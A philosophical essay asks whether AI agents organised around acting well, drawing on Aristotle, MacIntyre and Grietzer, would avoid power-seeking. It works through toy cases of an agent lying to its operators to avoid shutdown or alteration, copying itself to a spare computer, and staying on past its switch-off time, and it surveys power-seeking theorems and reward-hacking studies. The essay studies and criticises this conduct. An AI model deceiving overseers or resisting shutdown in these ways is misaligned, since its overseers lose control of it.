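Someone who would rather think than rule seems to have the least need of power. In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a person needs no external goods to contemplate, and that they may even get in the way, though he needs them insofar as he lives among other people. In *Politics* VII.3, he adds that thoughts complete in themselves are more truly active than thoughts that aim at results. So someone can agree that acting well requires activity and still not want to govern.

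But thinkers need other people too, at least for something like mathematics. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that any shared activity of this sort depends on organisations that pursue money and power. He calls such an activity a practice, meaning a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. His examples include chess, physics, farming, architecture and the making of family life. Since farming and architecture have products, his practices include both praxis and poiesis.

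MacIntyre distinguishes goods internal to a practice from goods external to it. He imagines teaching chess to a clever but unwilling child by giving her sweets for playing and more for winning. As long as she plays only for sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Perhaps she will come to care about what chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and then if she cheats, she defeats only herself. Sweets, money and status are external goods because she could get them in other ways. The more of them one person has, the less there usually is for others, but when a player discovers a new opening, everyone who plays chess gains.

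MacIntyre also argues that practices, though distinct from institutions, can't survive for long without them. Chess needs chess clubs, physics needs laboratories and medicine needs hospitals. Institutions have to acquire money and other material goods, they organise themselves around power and status, and they hand out all of these as rewards. Because practices depend on institutions, he argues, their ideals are always vulnerable to the institutions' acquisitiveness.

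Aristotle's generous man keeps some money so that he can give it to the right people. A hospital has a similar reason to keep money, since its doctors can't treat anyone without beds and medicines. But it has to employ a fundraiser, and the easiest way to judge him is by how much he raises, so more always counts as better. The hospital may then pursue wealth without limit even though every doctor in it wants only to treat patients well. The same could happen when a university department seeks books or, if it makes sense to think of an AI system as a mathematician, when such a system seeks more computing power.

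MacIntyre would keep institutions, but he says that practices can resist their corrupting power only if people have virtues such as justice, courage and truthfulness. A doctor needs courage, for example, to tell the director that a profitable operation does patients no good. This is plausible, though it puts a heavy burden on the doctor, because the director decides who gets promoted. If the hospital promotes people for the money they bring in, those who reach the top will tend to be people who never objected.

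The claim that practices need institutions also seems truer of some practices than others. Physics today needs expensive equipment, so it needs people who can raise and control large sums. Friendship, if we count it as a practice, needs very little. The man who sits with his sick friend on Thursdays needs a free afternoon, but it is hard to see how more money would help him do it.

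## What changes when good acts are added up?

A man who sits with a sick friend on Thursdays needs little more than a free afternoon. If he wanted to do as many friendly things as possible, he would also want money for travelling, good health and as many years as he could get. He would want more because he would be counting his friendly acts, though they would be no more a product than before.

### Ten steps and a switch

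Suppose an agent can do one thing in each of ten steps of time. Its operators will switch it off after the third step unless it uses the first step to prevent that, and the only way to prevent it is to tell them a lie. The lie is a base act, the opposite of a fine one. In every other step the agent can do whatever it cares about, so it has three useful steps if it leaves the switch alone and nine if it lies. Its choice depends on what it values:

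| What the agent values | Leaves the switch alone | Lies to prevent its use |
|---|---|---|
| As many widgets as possible, one per step | 3 | 9 |
| One house, which takes five steps | 0 | 1 |
| As many fine acts as possible, one per step | 3 | 9 |
| Fine acts, but a base beginning spoils the later ones | 3 | 0 |
| The present act only | 1 | 0 |

The widget agent lies because nine widgets are better than three. The house agent also lies, since it can't build a five-step house in three steps, though it would have no use for its freedom after the sixth step. The agent that wants as many fine acts as possible makes no product, but its numbers are the same as the widget agent's, so it lies too. It has a reason to lie because it totals its acts over time.

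An agent that adds up its fine acts has less reason to lie if it cares less about later steps than earlier ones. If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the agent lies only when that fraction is above about 0.69. An agent that cares only about its present act is the extreme case, where the fraction is zero.

### What the lie spoils

The agent that wants as many fine acts as possible reasons like the would-be ruler in *Politics* VII.3, who thinks supreme power is best because it allows the most fine actions. Aristotle first replies that robbers can't perform the fine actions they want power for. By this reasoning, the nine later acts in the example are worth nothing, so the agent leaves the switch alone and performs its three acts.

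The agent is still counting, however, and refuses to lie only because lying would result in fewer fine acts. The example assumes that the lie spoils every later act, which may be too strong. A usurper who jumps into a river to save a child seems to do something fine, whatever he did to get power. If four of the nine later acts stayed fine, lying would result in four fine acts instead of three, and the agent would lie.

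Aristotle's second reply is that no later success can make up for the departure from virtue. An agent that accepted this could admit that all nine later acts would be fine. It would still put avoiding base acts first, and compare numbers of fine acts only between lives equally free of base ones. It would therefore choose three fine acts without a lie over nine, or nine thousand, with a lie. This choice doesn't depend on how far the lie spoils the later acts, which seems an advantage.

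The second reply is easy to misread as "do as few base acts as possible in your life." Suppose the operators plan to alter the agent after the third step instead of switching it off, and the altered agent will do something base in each of the seven remaining steps. An agent that followed the misreading would lie to prevent the alteration, because one base act is fewer than seven. It would be adding up acts again, but minimising base ones instead of maximising fine ones.

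Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality*, in The Gradient, describes a similar problem for AI systems that are "corrigible", which roughly means willing to let people correct them or switch them off. If a designer gave a system the goal of behaving as corrigibly as possible over its lifetime, it would have a reason to seize power now, because the people around it might one day make it less corrigible. Grietzer also describes a system that has to honour conflicting values when it deals with humans, and decides to replace humans with beings who don't force it to choose.

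So an agent that properly followed Aristotle's second reply would have to treat the lie it is about to tell differently from lies it might tell later. The reason against lying would apply to its present choice, and it couldn't treat refusals to lie as something to accumulate. This is close to Müller's view that acting well is the standard for what we do rather than a purpose we plan to bring about.

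### Fetching timber

The agent that cares only about its present act has no trouble with the switch. If it can either do something fine or tell a lie in the first step, it does the fine thing. It would do the same if a million steps were to follow, or if it were threatened with alteration.

An agent that looks only at the present act has the drawback that it makes no provision for later action. Suppose a woman can spend today fetching timber, which helps nobody today, and use it tomorrow to mend a family's leaking roof. She could instead spend both days reading to a lonely neighbour. If mending the roof is worth three units of fineness and a day's reading is worth one, fetching the timber is the better plan. But an agent that looks only at the present act will read to the neighbour today, because reading is worth one and fetching timber is worth nothing. Tomorrow it will have no timber, so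 it will read again. For the same reason, it would never save up to repay a debt or learn a skill it needed for helping people.

Someone could reply that carrying the planks is already a generous act, because the woman is doing it for the family. Aristotle would probably agree, since his generous man looks after his property to help others with it. This seems right, and it lets the agent prepare again, but it also restores some of the incentives that were removed by looking only at the present act. If fetching timber is fine because of the roof, then eating breakfast, guarding the timber and staying in working order are also fine to some extent, because she can't mend the roof without them. The lie would still be base. But if she could avoid being stopped without doing anything base, doing so might now count as part of her generosity.

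It is also unclear how long a present act lasts. If building a house for a family is one generous act that takes five steps, then an agent that will be switched off after the third step can't complete its present act. It still has no reason to lie to avoid being switched off if building a house isn't generous when it begins with a lie, but it would now lose something by being switched off.

### Can we add up fine acts at all?

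The counting agents treat fine acts as equal units, but Aristotle says a good man would choose one great and fine action over many trivial ones. We might hope that fine acts can't be added up, so that an agent that understood them could never reason as the would-be ruler does.

Grietzer makes a similar argument about practices. A philosopher choosing what to work on can sensibly ask which work would do most for philosophy. But if we think Aristotle's achievements were the greatest in the subject, we could also ask whether to fill the universe with independent copies of classical Greek philosophy, or whether copies with the same contents should count for less. Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers, because the idea of overall excellence in philosophy loses its meaning outside the choices of someone trying to do philosophy well.

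This seems plausible for copies of Greek philosophy, but it does little to refute the would-be ruler. He only has to judge that the fine things he could do with the treasury and the army are better, taken together, than those he could do as a private citizen, and he can judge that without an exact total. People make rough comparisons like this whenever they choose a career, and a doctor who thinks she will do more good in a poor district than in a rich one isn't confused. So the would-be ruler's mistake has more to do with what he is willing to do for the larger number of good acts than with the comparison itself.

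### Everything maximises something

Someone might object that all five agents in the table are maximisers, since each picks the option with the higher number, including the two that won't lie. On this view, if the same is true of any agent, then praxis is only a special case of pursuing a goal, and the arguments about power apply to it too.

The objection rests on a correct claim, that any behaviour maximises some utility function if a whole history of the world, including everything the agent does in it, can count as an outcome. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so we can give 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as it in fact would, and 0 to all the others. The agent's behaviour maximises this function, however odd that behaviour is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any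 history of behaviour, and credits a discussion by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses the example of a creature that just twitches.

This redescription is possible for agents that care how they act. For the agent that puts avoiding base acts first, we could add one point for each fine act and subtract ten for a lie. Lying then scores minus one and leaving the switch alone scores three. Any penalty above six would work here, but no fixed penalty would be enough for an agent with an unlimited number of steps.

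The objection shows little because any behaviour, even twitching, can be described as maximising a utility function. We therefore can't infer from the fact that an agent maximises one whether it will gather steel, repay its debts or twitch. We also couldn't have used the function to predict the behaviour, since we had to know the behaviour to construct it. The paperclip argument needed a particular function, one that counted only paperclips. An agent whose function takes away ten points for a lie is also a maximiser, and it leaves the switch alone.

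A related, seemingly stronger argument limits what an agent can do only if we assume something about what the agent cares about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2017 that agents who don't behave as if they were maximising a utility function will waste their resources. He imagined a restaurant customer who happily pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so keeps losing money without limit. Steven Byrnes, who writes on AI safety, replies in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that this is a mistake only if the customer cares which pizza he ends up with. If he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, he is getting entertainment for very little money.

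Byrnes still thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI systems to care about the distant future. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between consistent choice and having goals. These may be good reasons to expect the agents people build to resemble the widget agent. But they would be evidence about what people are likely to build, which redescription alone doesn't give us.

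### Valuing states

The redescription argument no longer works if outcomes are states of the world instead of whole histories. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two rooms forever or walk back and forth between them, and its reward at each moment depends only on which room it is in. If one room is better, the agent should stay there. If they are equally good, walking back and forth is as good as staying, but no better. So no way of rewarding the rooms makes walking back and forth the single best option. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about a similar pair of states.

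Some virtuous behaviour is also hard to describe as valuing certain states of the world. A harbour watchman should ring a bell when he sees a ship. If we rewarded him for states in which the bell rings exactly when there is a ship, he could do equally well by scaring ships away and never ringing it. We want his ringing to respond to the ships, and we can't tell whether it does just from a state in which the bell and the ships match.

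Turner and colleagues later proved that agents that value states do tend to keep their options open. They use a standard model, a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and each act determines its chances of reaching the next one. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent is optimal, so it collects as much reward as possible on average, though it may give later rewards less weight.

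The result is about "most" reward functions, in a sense defined by reshuffling a function's rewards among the states. One option tends to be better than another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its reshuffled versions favour the first option as favour the second.

For example, suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of four states, each with a different reward, and one of the states is being switched off. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and being switched off gets the highest in only six. An agent that cares about its long-run average reward will therefore avoid being switched off in the other 18. Most assignments favour staying on because three of the four states require it, not because the agent wishes to live.

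Turner and colleagues similarly define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an optimal agent can expect to do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect half a point per step, while an agent that can choose which of two states to stay in can expect two thirds, since it will take the better one. They also apply the result to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. A player who dies has only the "game over" state, while one who survives can reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

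Turner and colleagues conclude that agents like this would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense. The proofs cover only optimal agents in finite environments, although Turner and Tadepalli argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many other ways of making decisions have the same tendency. The reshuffling also counts every version of a reward function equally, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that it may be hard to find versions that don't reward bad forms of power-seeking.

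### Valuing histories

These results can also apply to an agent organised as praxis, which would care about what it does as well as about the state of the world. Valuing whole histories can even make the problem worse. Suppose the agent can choose between two acts in each ordinary step of the example. If it leaves the switch alone, it makes three choices and has 8 possible histories, while if it lies, it makes nine choices and has 512. If we rank all 520 histories at random, the best one begins with the lie about 98% of the time. One commenter on Byrnes's post cites Turner for a similar finding, that preferences over whole histories lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states.

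The number changes if the operators lock the agent away after the third step instead of switching it off. Suppose it can still go through the motions of either act without affecting anyone, and that it ranks histories only by its own motions. Each of its three possible first moves, the two ordinary acts and the lie, then leads to 512 histories. Each move, including the lie, comes out best in a third of the arbitrary rankings, so this agent has no general reason to avoid being locked away.

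Neither of these agents is much like a virtuous one, because a virtuous agent doesn't rank its acts arbitrarily. Nor does it value mere motions, since a woman who counts out imaginary coins in a locked room hasn't repaid anybody. The comparison still shows that to tell whether an agent will resist the switch, we need to know how it values histories or acts, not just that it values them.

### Letting people stay in control

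Byrnes distinguishes preferences about future states from other kinds. An agent with only preferences about future states chooses between two courses of action by comparing what the world will be like after each is over, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. He thinks corrigibility doesn't fit the first kind. A corrigible AI, as he uses the term, lets people switch it off and repairs the switch if it breaks, but doesn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone to press it.

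Byrnes's example is the idea that humans will remain in control. An AI that cared only about the end result might aim for humans to end up in control, and could achieve this by taking power from them now and giving it back much later. Remaining in control is about the whole period. Byrnes compares it to going to a football game, which involves what people do and expect on the day, not just how things are afterwards.

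Byrnes then describes an AI that wants paperclips but is also corrigible. It gives each plan one score for how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and another for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and chooses a plan that does well on both. Byrnes thinks this AI wouldn't plan to make itself less corrigible, because that plan would score very badly on human control.

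Whether this works depends a lot on how the AI combines the scores. Suppose it adds a fixed bonus to any plan that leaves humans in control, and faces the ten-step choice with paperclips in place of widgets. Lying gains it six paperclips, so any bonus worth more than six would stop it from lying. With a thousand steps, lying would gain it 996, and a bonus of ten would no longer be enough. A designer would have to cap what paperclips can add, as Grietzer's decision rule caps the value of future acts, or make human control something that no number of paperclips can outweigh. Byrnes allows for this, since he says the AI might use "something more complicated" than an average.

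One of Byrnes's critics points out that if an AI merely prefers that pressing the switch and turning off go together, it has a reason to manipulate people into pressing the switch or leaving it alone. This is the watchman's problem again, because we want the AI to turn off in response to the press. In the comments on *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, another critic complains that Byrnes hasn't put "the humans will remain in control" into mathematics, and that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on the problem and found that concrete proposals kept failing. Byrnes answers that nobody knows how to formalise "going to the football game" either, though people obviously understand it. He also says that he meant to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, and that he has become somewhat more sceptical about it since writing a later post that develops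 the idea.

Byrnes's distinction doesn't explain why the agent that totals its fine acts would lie. That agent cares about what it does along the way, so its preferences seem not to be about the future. But if we treat the lie as the whole course of action, the nine fine acts come after it, and the agent seems to care about the future. We could also imagine that it marks each fine act on a wall and wants as many marks as possible at the end.

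### Breaking the switch by accident

Any pattern of choice can be redescribed as maximising something, so Grietzer more usefully defines a consequentialist agent by how it values histories. If two complete histories differ only in whether the agent itself performs a certain act, a consequentialist agent gives them nearly the same value.

In the ten-step example, suppose the agent lives through all ten steps. In one history it told the lie. In the other it told no lie, did nothing else of note in the first step, and stayed on because the switch happened to break. The widget agent has nine widgets in both histories, and the agent that totals fine acts has nine fine acts in both, so neither cares which history is real. By Grietzer's test, then, the agent that totals fine acts belongs with the widget agent, as it did in the table.

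The agent whose later acts are spoilt by a base beginning is very different. It counts nine fine acts if the switch broke by accident and none if it lied, so its count depends almost entirely on what it did itself. The same is true of an agent that thinks nothing can make up for a lie. Grietzer accepts that we can still describe such agents as maximising a utility function, but says the function looks unnatural and relies on concepts that already involve complicated relations between acts and outcomes. That seems right, since a function that values repaying debts, for example, has to distinguish thirty coins that the woman owed and paid from thirty coins that a stranger left at the door.

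The test still misses an agent that wants to do as few base acts as possible in its life. That agent cares a great deal whether it lied or the switch merely broke, so it isn't consequentialist in Grietzer's sense. Yet it will lie to its operators if they plan to alter it in a way that would make it do seven base acts later, because it treats its own later acts as results to manage, much as the widget agent treats widgets.

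## Could an AI system be organised around acting well?

An AI system organised around acting well couldn't just try to do as few bad acts as possible, because it would then lie today to prevent worse acts tomorrow. It also couldn't consider only its present act, or it would never fetch timber to mend a roof. Peli Grietzer suggests a way to avoid both problems in *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient. He argues that rational people don't have goals, in the sense of final states towards which they direct everything they do, and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. Instead, he argues, people fit their actions to practices.

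### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Grietzer borrows the word "practice" from MacIntyre but defines it by cause and effect. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. Within it, actions that score well by the standards tend to bring about later actions that do too. His examples include mathematics, art, athletics, friendship and romance.

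His main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists qualities such as elegance and rigour, but he thinks the very best work also belongs to a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to later ones. Suppose two people prove the same theorem, one by a long calculation and the other by an idea that lets colleagues settle three further problems. On this account the second proof is better mathematics, partly because of what it makes possible.

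Grietzer's formula for this pattern is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well, rather than by any means that would lead to more of it. He thinks the formula also fits moral qualities. Someone who cares about honesty will want more of it in the world, but will promote it only in honest ways.

Grietzer's account differs somewhat from Aristotle's praxis, because his mathematician cares a good deal about what follows from her work, and he thinks she has to. If her reasoning mattered only as an exercise of reason, mathematics would be a kind of ritual, and it wouldn't matter whether she got anywhere. But if each piece of mathematics mattered only for the mathematics it led to, we would never find anything that made the work worth doing. Aristotle makes a similar complaint about desire that always aims at something further. Grietzer concludes that the good of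 mathematics lies in taking part well in a process that has no final stage.

### The billionaire's long division

Doing good mathematics would be a poor way to promote mathematics if good work seldom led to more good work. So Grietzer sets a condition he calls material efficacy. The acts highest in a quality such as mathematical excellence must also be roughly the acts that do most to bring about more of it later.

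The comparison covers only acts within the practice, so it excludes blackmailing a minister into tripling research grants, even though that might do more for mathematics than any proof. Even within the practice, the match holds only in ordinary circumstances. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who promises mathematics 100 billion dollars if a leading mathematician, Jacob Lurie, does some long division by hand. The long division would then be the most useful mathematics anyone could do, but it wouldn't be excellent.

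Grietzer uses science to show why people should keep to good work. Scientists can spread what they believe to be true by submitting research, but they could also use propaganda, threats, bribery and fraud. He credits the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright with showing that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably use these other methods. When scientists keep to research, their colleagues can test a mistaken idea before it spreads, so the future of the subject doesn't depend on one person's theory about where it should go.

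An agent that promotes mathematics only mathematically won't blackmail the minister, whether or not the efficacy condition holds. If the condition does hold, excellent work is nearly the best way to get more excellent work, so this restraint won't leave the agent far behind one that will try anything.

This is an empirical claim, and it may be least reliable for the systems that worry people most. A very capable AI system might have options that no mathematician has had, and some of them might do far more for mathematics than any proof. Grietzer allows that a planner able to simulate civilisations might not need to make excellent contributions to achieve its goals. But he thinks we should welcome the loss in such unusual cases. The future kindness that a ruthless maximiser of kindness would produce is probably not the kindness we want.

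### Does gathering computers count as mathematics?

Grietzer asks whether an AI system devoted to mathematics would be safe by default. He thinks an AI trained to promote mathematics mathematically would try to influence the future only by contributing excellent mathematics. But he isn't sure which acts count as part of doing mathematics. For example, a human mathematician picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office, and perhaps buys amphetamines, while an AI mathematician opens a programming console, searches the web for papers, and perhaps "harvests Earth for compute". He calls these questions complex rather than nonsensical and thinks the prospects are good but not simple.

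The bus example shows why it is hard to decide what counts as part of mathematics. If mathematics includes whatever a mathematician needs to work, it includes the bus, but then it seems to include computers too, and a system can always use more of them. If mathematics includes only proving and explaining things, its standards don't cover how to get to the office or how many computers to buy.

Grietzer answers that practices rely on support practices, such as coaching athletes, raising money, or counselling couples, each with its own standards. A good couples' therapist helps a marriage without becoming part of it, and presumably wouldn't lie to the husband to save it. MacIntyre assigned this work to institutions and worried that they would corrupt the practices they served. Grietzer worries more about harm to outsiders, and imagines an AI therapist that treats a couple on Mars properly but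 harvests the Earth for computing power to become a better therapist to them.

The standards of marriage and therapy don't rule this out, so he turns to the virtues. He treats kindness, honesty and respect as practices with no subject matter of their own. People do mathematics only some of the time, but they can do anything kindly or unkindly. These virtues govern how people engaged in any other practice treat those outside it. The therapist on Mars should leave the Earth alone because taking it would be neither respectful nor peaceful.

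That seems the right reason, but it makes the idea of a practice much less important. Grietzer hoped that the nature of mathematics would limit what an AI mathematician cared about. Once the system needs electricity and computers, the limit comes mainly from its honesty and its respect for other people, as it would for an AI system that ran a shipping company.

### How much is a later act worth?

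Grietzer turns this into a rule for choosing acts. The agent gives each available act a score with two parts and does the act that scores highest. The first part depends on the quality of the act itself, for example how honest it is, and has a fixed maximum. The second depends on the total quality the agent expects its later acts to have if it does this one, and has a smaller maximum. In a footnote, Grietzer suggests a third part for the later acts of other agents.

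He doesn't give particular functions, so we have to choose some to see how the rule behaves. Let *q* be the quality of the present act, from 0 for a wholly base act to 1 for a wholly fine one, and let *S* be the total quality of the later acts. Suppose the score is

*q* + 0.5(1 − e^(−*S*/5)).

The part for later acts starts at zero and gets ever closer to 0.5 as *S* grows, but never reaches it.

In the ten-step example, an agent that leaves its switch alone acts for three steps, while one that uses the first step to prevent the shutdown can act in the other nine.

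| What the agent does in the first step | Quality of that act | Total quality of later acts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone and does something fine | 1 | 2 | 1.16 |
| Prevents the shutdown by a wholly base act | 0 | 9 | 0.42 |
| Prevents it by an act that it rates at 0.75 | 0.75 | 9 | 1.17 |

The agent won't tell a wholly base lie to keep running, because nine later fine acts add only 0.42 to its score. Even a million would add less than 0.5, so a longer future wouldn't change its choice. The agent also won't lie to stop its operators from altering it so that it does seven base acts, provided base acts count as zero, because the scores are then the same.

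The function I have used has a ceiling but no floor, so it would give the wrong result if base acts counted as less than zero. A long enough run of future base acts would then outweigh one lie now. Grietzer asks for a bounded function, which should have both a ceiling and a floor.

The rule allows some preparation. If a day's reading to the neighbour is worth 1 and mending the roof is worth 3, as before, the woman fetches timber for the roof only if she rates the fetching itself above about 0.87, nearly as high as the reading.

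The agent will choose to prevent a shutdown at a lower rating than it would need to choose carrying planks, because prevention adds more to the part of the score for later acts. It adds about 0.25, so the agent will give up about 0.25 in the quality of its present act to get it, and will choose prevention once it rates prevention above about 0.75. With a very long future ahead, a rating of about 0.66 would be enough.

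So the agent's safety depends on how it rates the ways of staying switched on. It would presumably rate lying to its operators near zero. But suppose it could copy itself onto a spare computer and leave a note. It might reason that nobody had lost anything, rate the copying at 0.8, and go ahead. The rule can't correct that mistake because it takes the ratings as given. The more ways to stay on the agent can think of, the greater the risk, because it has to overrate only one of them to act badly.

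The limit also applies to each choice separately, so an agent could do something slightly shabby today for the sake of its later acts, and do the same tomorrow for the same reason. Aristotle is stricter in his reply to the would-be ruler. He says no later success can make up for a departure from virtue, whereas under Grietzer's rule later acts can make up for a small one.

### A program for a loyal friend

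Some people doubt that any procedure of this kind could work. In a 2025 forum discussion, *is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven agents*, one participant argued that intelligence needs some method for turning it into action. Consequentialism provides one, since an agent can predict the results of its options and pick the best by some measure. The participant had looked for a method based on virtue and found none convincing.

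The participant's example is a program that acts as a loyal friend. A programmer could think of the situations such a friend might meet and write code for each one. This program wouldn't seek power, because it would do only what the programmer had specified, but the programmer's work would grow with every new situation. A chess program, by contrast, searches through possible moves and uses a table of what each piece is worth, so nobody has to write down what it should do in each position.

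Another participant replied that virtue, for Aristotle, includes practical wisdom, which involves foreseeing consequences. The objector agreed that a virtuous procedure could make predictions, but asked how it would turn them into choices. The other participant then fell back on the claim that anything that makes decisions implies a utility function. The objector answered that if we derived such a function from the choices of a rather stupid agent, the agent would score worse on it after becoming cleverer and correcting its mistakes. This seems right, because a function that only records an agent's past choices gives it no guidance on how to use more intelligence.

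Another suggestion was an agent with an inner part that plans for results and an outer part that tries to embody virtues and sets the inner part's tasks. A critic thought this hid most of the difficulty, since anyone who could make a planner that reliably served virtues could probably make one that reliably served people. The critic added that we would want such an agent to do some very hard things, such as stopping other AI systems from taking over, and the easiest way to do them might be for the agent to become powerful enough to take over.

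Grietzer's rule is an answer to the objector's question, since it specifies how to get from predictions to a choice and can use all the agent's foresight. But something has to rate the acts, and if that were a list of situations somebody wrote by hand, the objection would apply to the list.

### Becoming president in order to act

In an appendix, Grietzer describes how training by reward could work if several conditions hold. A designer would reward a system for the quality of its acts, such as their kindness, and limit the total reward. Grietzer expects a language model to rate the acts.

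Rewarding kind acts in familiar situations must make the system kind in unfamiliar ones. The system must also be able to keep getting better at whatever else its users need without becoming less kind. His example is an engineering manager. The most effective kind of manager may be ruthless, but a nice one can keep learning to manage better without becoming less nice. Finally, designers must be able to use the trained system to build a new judge of kindness that human experts think is better than the old one, and then repeat the process.

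Acting kindly sometimes takes money or reputation, and seeking power might be a quicker way to get them. His remaining condition is that there usually be kind acts that earn roughly as much of what further kindness needs as seeking power would. For example, someone who dreams of great acting could become President of the United States and then go on the stage, since famous directors would be eager to help. Or she could join a regional theatre, act well, and get invited to work with better directors. Her skills and reputation would be less useful for other purposes than a president's, but they would be enough for acting.

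The example is convincing when applied to people because becoming president takes decades and nearly always fails. It would be less so for a system that could acquire a great deal of influence in an afternoon. Such a system would lose little acting time by taking the detour, so the rating of the detour itself would have to keep it in the regional theatre.

Grietzer also thinks that such agents would be more stable than maximisers. A government that wants as much democracy as possible might set up a secret police to kill agitators, and increase the police budget whenever the police reported finding one. The police could grow until they distorted the aim they were meant to serve. But he argues that if every part of the government has to promote democracy democratically, success strengthens the right habits in every part. This is plausible when the reward goes to acts that really are democratic.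 If whoever judges the acts made a consistent mistake, the same process would presumably strengthen that mistake in every part.

There is some evidence that training on a few cases can change behaviour in many others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a small language model that would help with nearly anything. They trained versions of it on sample answers that another model had revised to fit a written set of principles, or "constitution". One constitution was consequentialist, one was based on duties, one on Aristotelian virtue, and one on the idea that AI systems should be subordinate to people. For some versions, the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. These versions still did better than the original model on a broad test of harmful requests, including kinds of harm deliberately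 excluded from their training.

So a virtue doesn't have to be a list of situations, which weakens the objection about the loyal friend. But the other constitutions also carried over, though not equally well, so the result is weaker support for virtue. The researchers also checked that the models had picked up the right outlook by asking whether they agreed with statements such as one about striving to develop honesty, courage and compassion, but a model could agree with that without acting on it.

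*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows that a trained character can carry over to one test and not another. The researchers used a constitution to train versions of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model. The trained models cheated less on tasks whose instructions revealed how to exploit the grading, such as writing a thank-you note that would earn points for words like "grateful". On a set of programming tasks, they cheated about as often as before. The training also taught them to prefer certain cheeses and American companies almost every time. A preference for particular cheeses presumably doesn't meet Grietzer's conditions, so a model's ability to learn a trait this way is weak evidence that the trait meets them.

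### Beds and oaks

Fourie approaches the question through Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is. A wooden bed can burn, but it burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart, somebody has to rebuild it. Fourie counts AI systems as artefacts. Their behaviour may be complicated, but their ends come from the people who design, train and use them.

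These ends can also differ, since the company that trains a system may reward one thing, the organisation that runs it may want another, and the user may want a third. Fourie holds that the means an end requires depend on how long the system pursues it and in what environment. If training rewards long-range planning and resources are scarce where the system runs, it may gather resources although no designer asked for that. Other unwanted behaviour arises by coincidence, just as Aristotle's man goes to the market for another reason and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie therefore thinks people should expect instrumental goals in advanced AI and manage them, for example by reducing how far ahead systems plan.

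A system whose designers gave it the end of acting kindly would still need electricity, memory and somewhere to run. Grietzer's rule limits what the system will do to meet these needs, but doesn't remove them. In the example, the limit was about 0.25 of a fine act. Grietzer, too, is therefore proposing a way to manage instrumental goals. His has an advantage over a shorter planning horizon, because a system that plans only an hour ahead will never fetch the timber, while one that limits the value of later acts can still plan for next year.

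They disagree more deeply about whether acting well could be the system's own end. For Aristotle, a just person chooses just acts for themselves, and it's hard to say that of something whose ends all come from elsewhere. A reader who commented on the Substack copy of Grietzer's essay made a related objection. For a machine, doing well as a machine may mean optimising, and then the formula amounts only to "optimise optimisation optimally". If it means something else, Grietzer has to say what, and why it should resemble human virtue. The reader added that giving machines human virtues from outside looks like what the dishonest scientists do to science, since it overrides a practice's own methods.

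People also get their virtues partly from outside. In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the virtues don't arise in us by nature, and that we become just by doing just acts, usually because somebody makes us do them when we are young. So a character isn't disqualified just because someone imposed it. But Aristotle also says that we are by nature able to receive the virtues, and he thinks that having them makes someone a better human being. Honesty certainly makes an AI system better for us to have, but it isn't clear that it makes it a better AI system in the way that virtue makes someone a better human being.

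This may matter less than it seems for the question of power, because operators can switch off a system that reliably refuses to lie to them, whoever the refusal really belongs to. But Fourie's account raises a doubt about whether the system would be reliable. He says that nothing in an artefact holds it to the function its makers intended, so people can put it to new uses, and it can develop behaviour its makers didn't foresee. Someone could retrain an honest system to lie, probably faster than they could corrupt an honest person.

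### An extra hour

*Aligning to Virtues*, a forum post, makes a practical case for giving AI systems virtues. A system that pursues certain outcomes has a reason to acquire power, which brings it into conflict with everyone who wants something else or doesn't trust it. A system that follows fixed rules is safer but rigid. It might avoid lying and still mislead people, whereas an honest system would try to make sure people had understood it. A system that simply obeys will do terrible things if a malicious user tells it to.

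Virtues also let a system take its situation into account. According to the post, something harmless for one AI system to do may be very harmful if a million do it. Rules can't cover every such difference in advance, but a considerate system might notice it.

The main drawback, according to the post, is that virtues leave AI systems more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether the training has worked. Suppose an AI system managing repairs to a family's roof is told to switch itself off at six. At six the roof is still open and it is about to rain, and the system stays on until seven. An inspector can see that it broke the rule. If its designers had instead told it to be conscientious, the inspector would have to decide whether it stayed on for the family's sake or has begun to find good reasons for staying on.

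Several commenters on the post thought this was a serious problem. One pointed out how easily someone can describe aggression as a virtue, calling it justice to attack opponents who broke their word and benevolence to rule people who lack our civilised habits. Another asked what a dutiful system would be dutiful to. These worries are plausible, since Aristotle himself thought that slavery benefited slaves.

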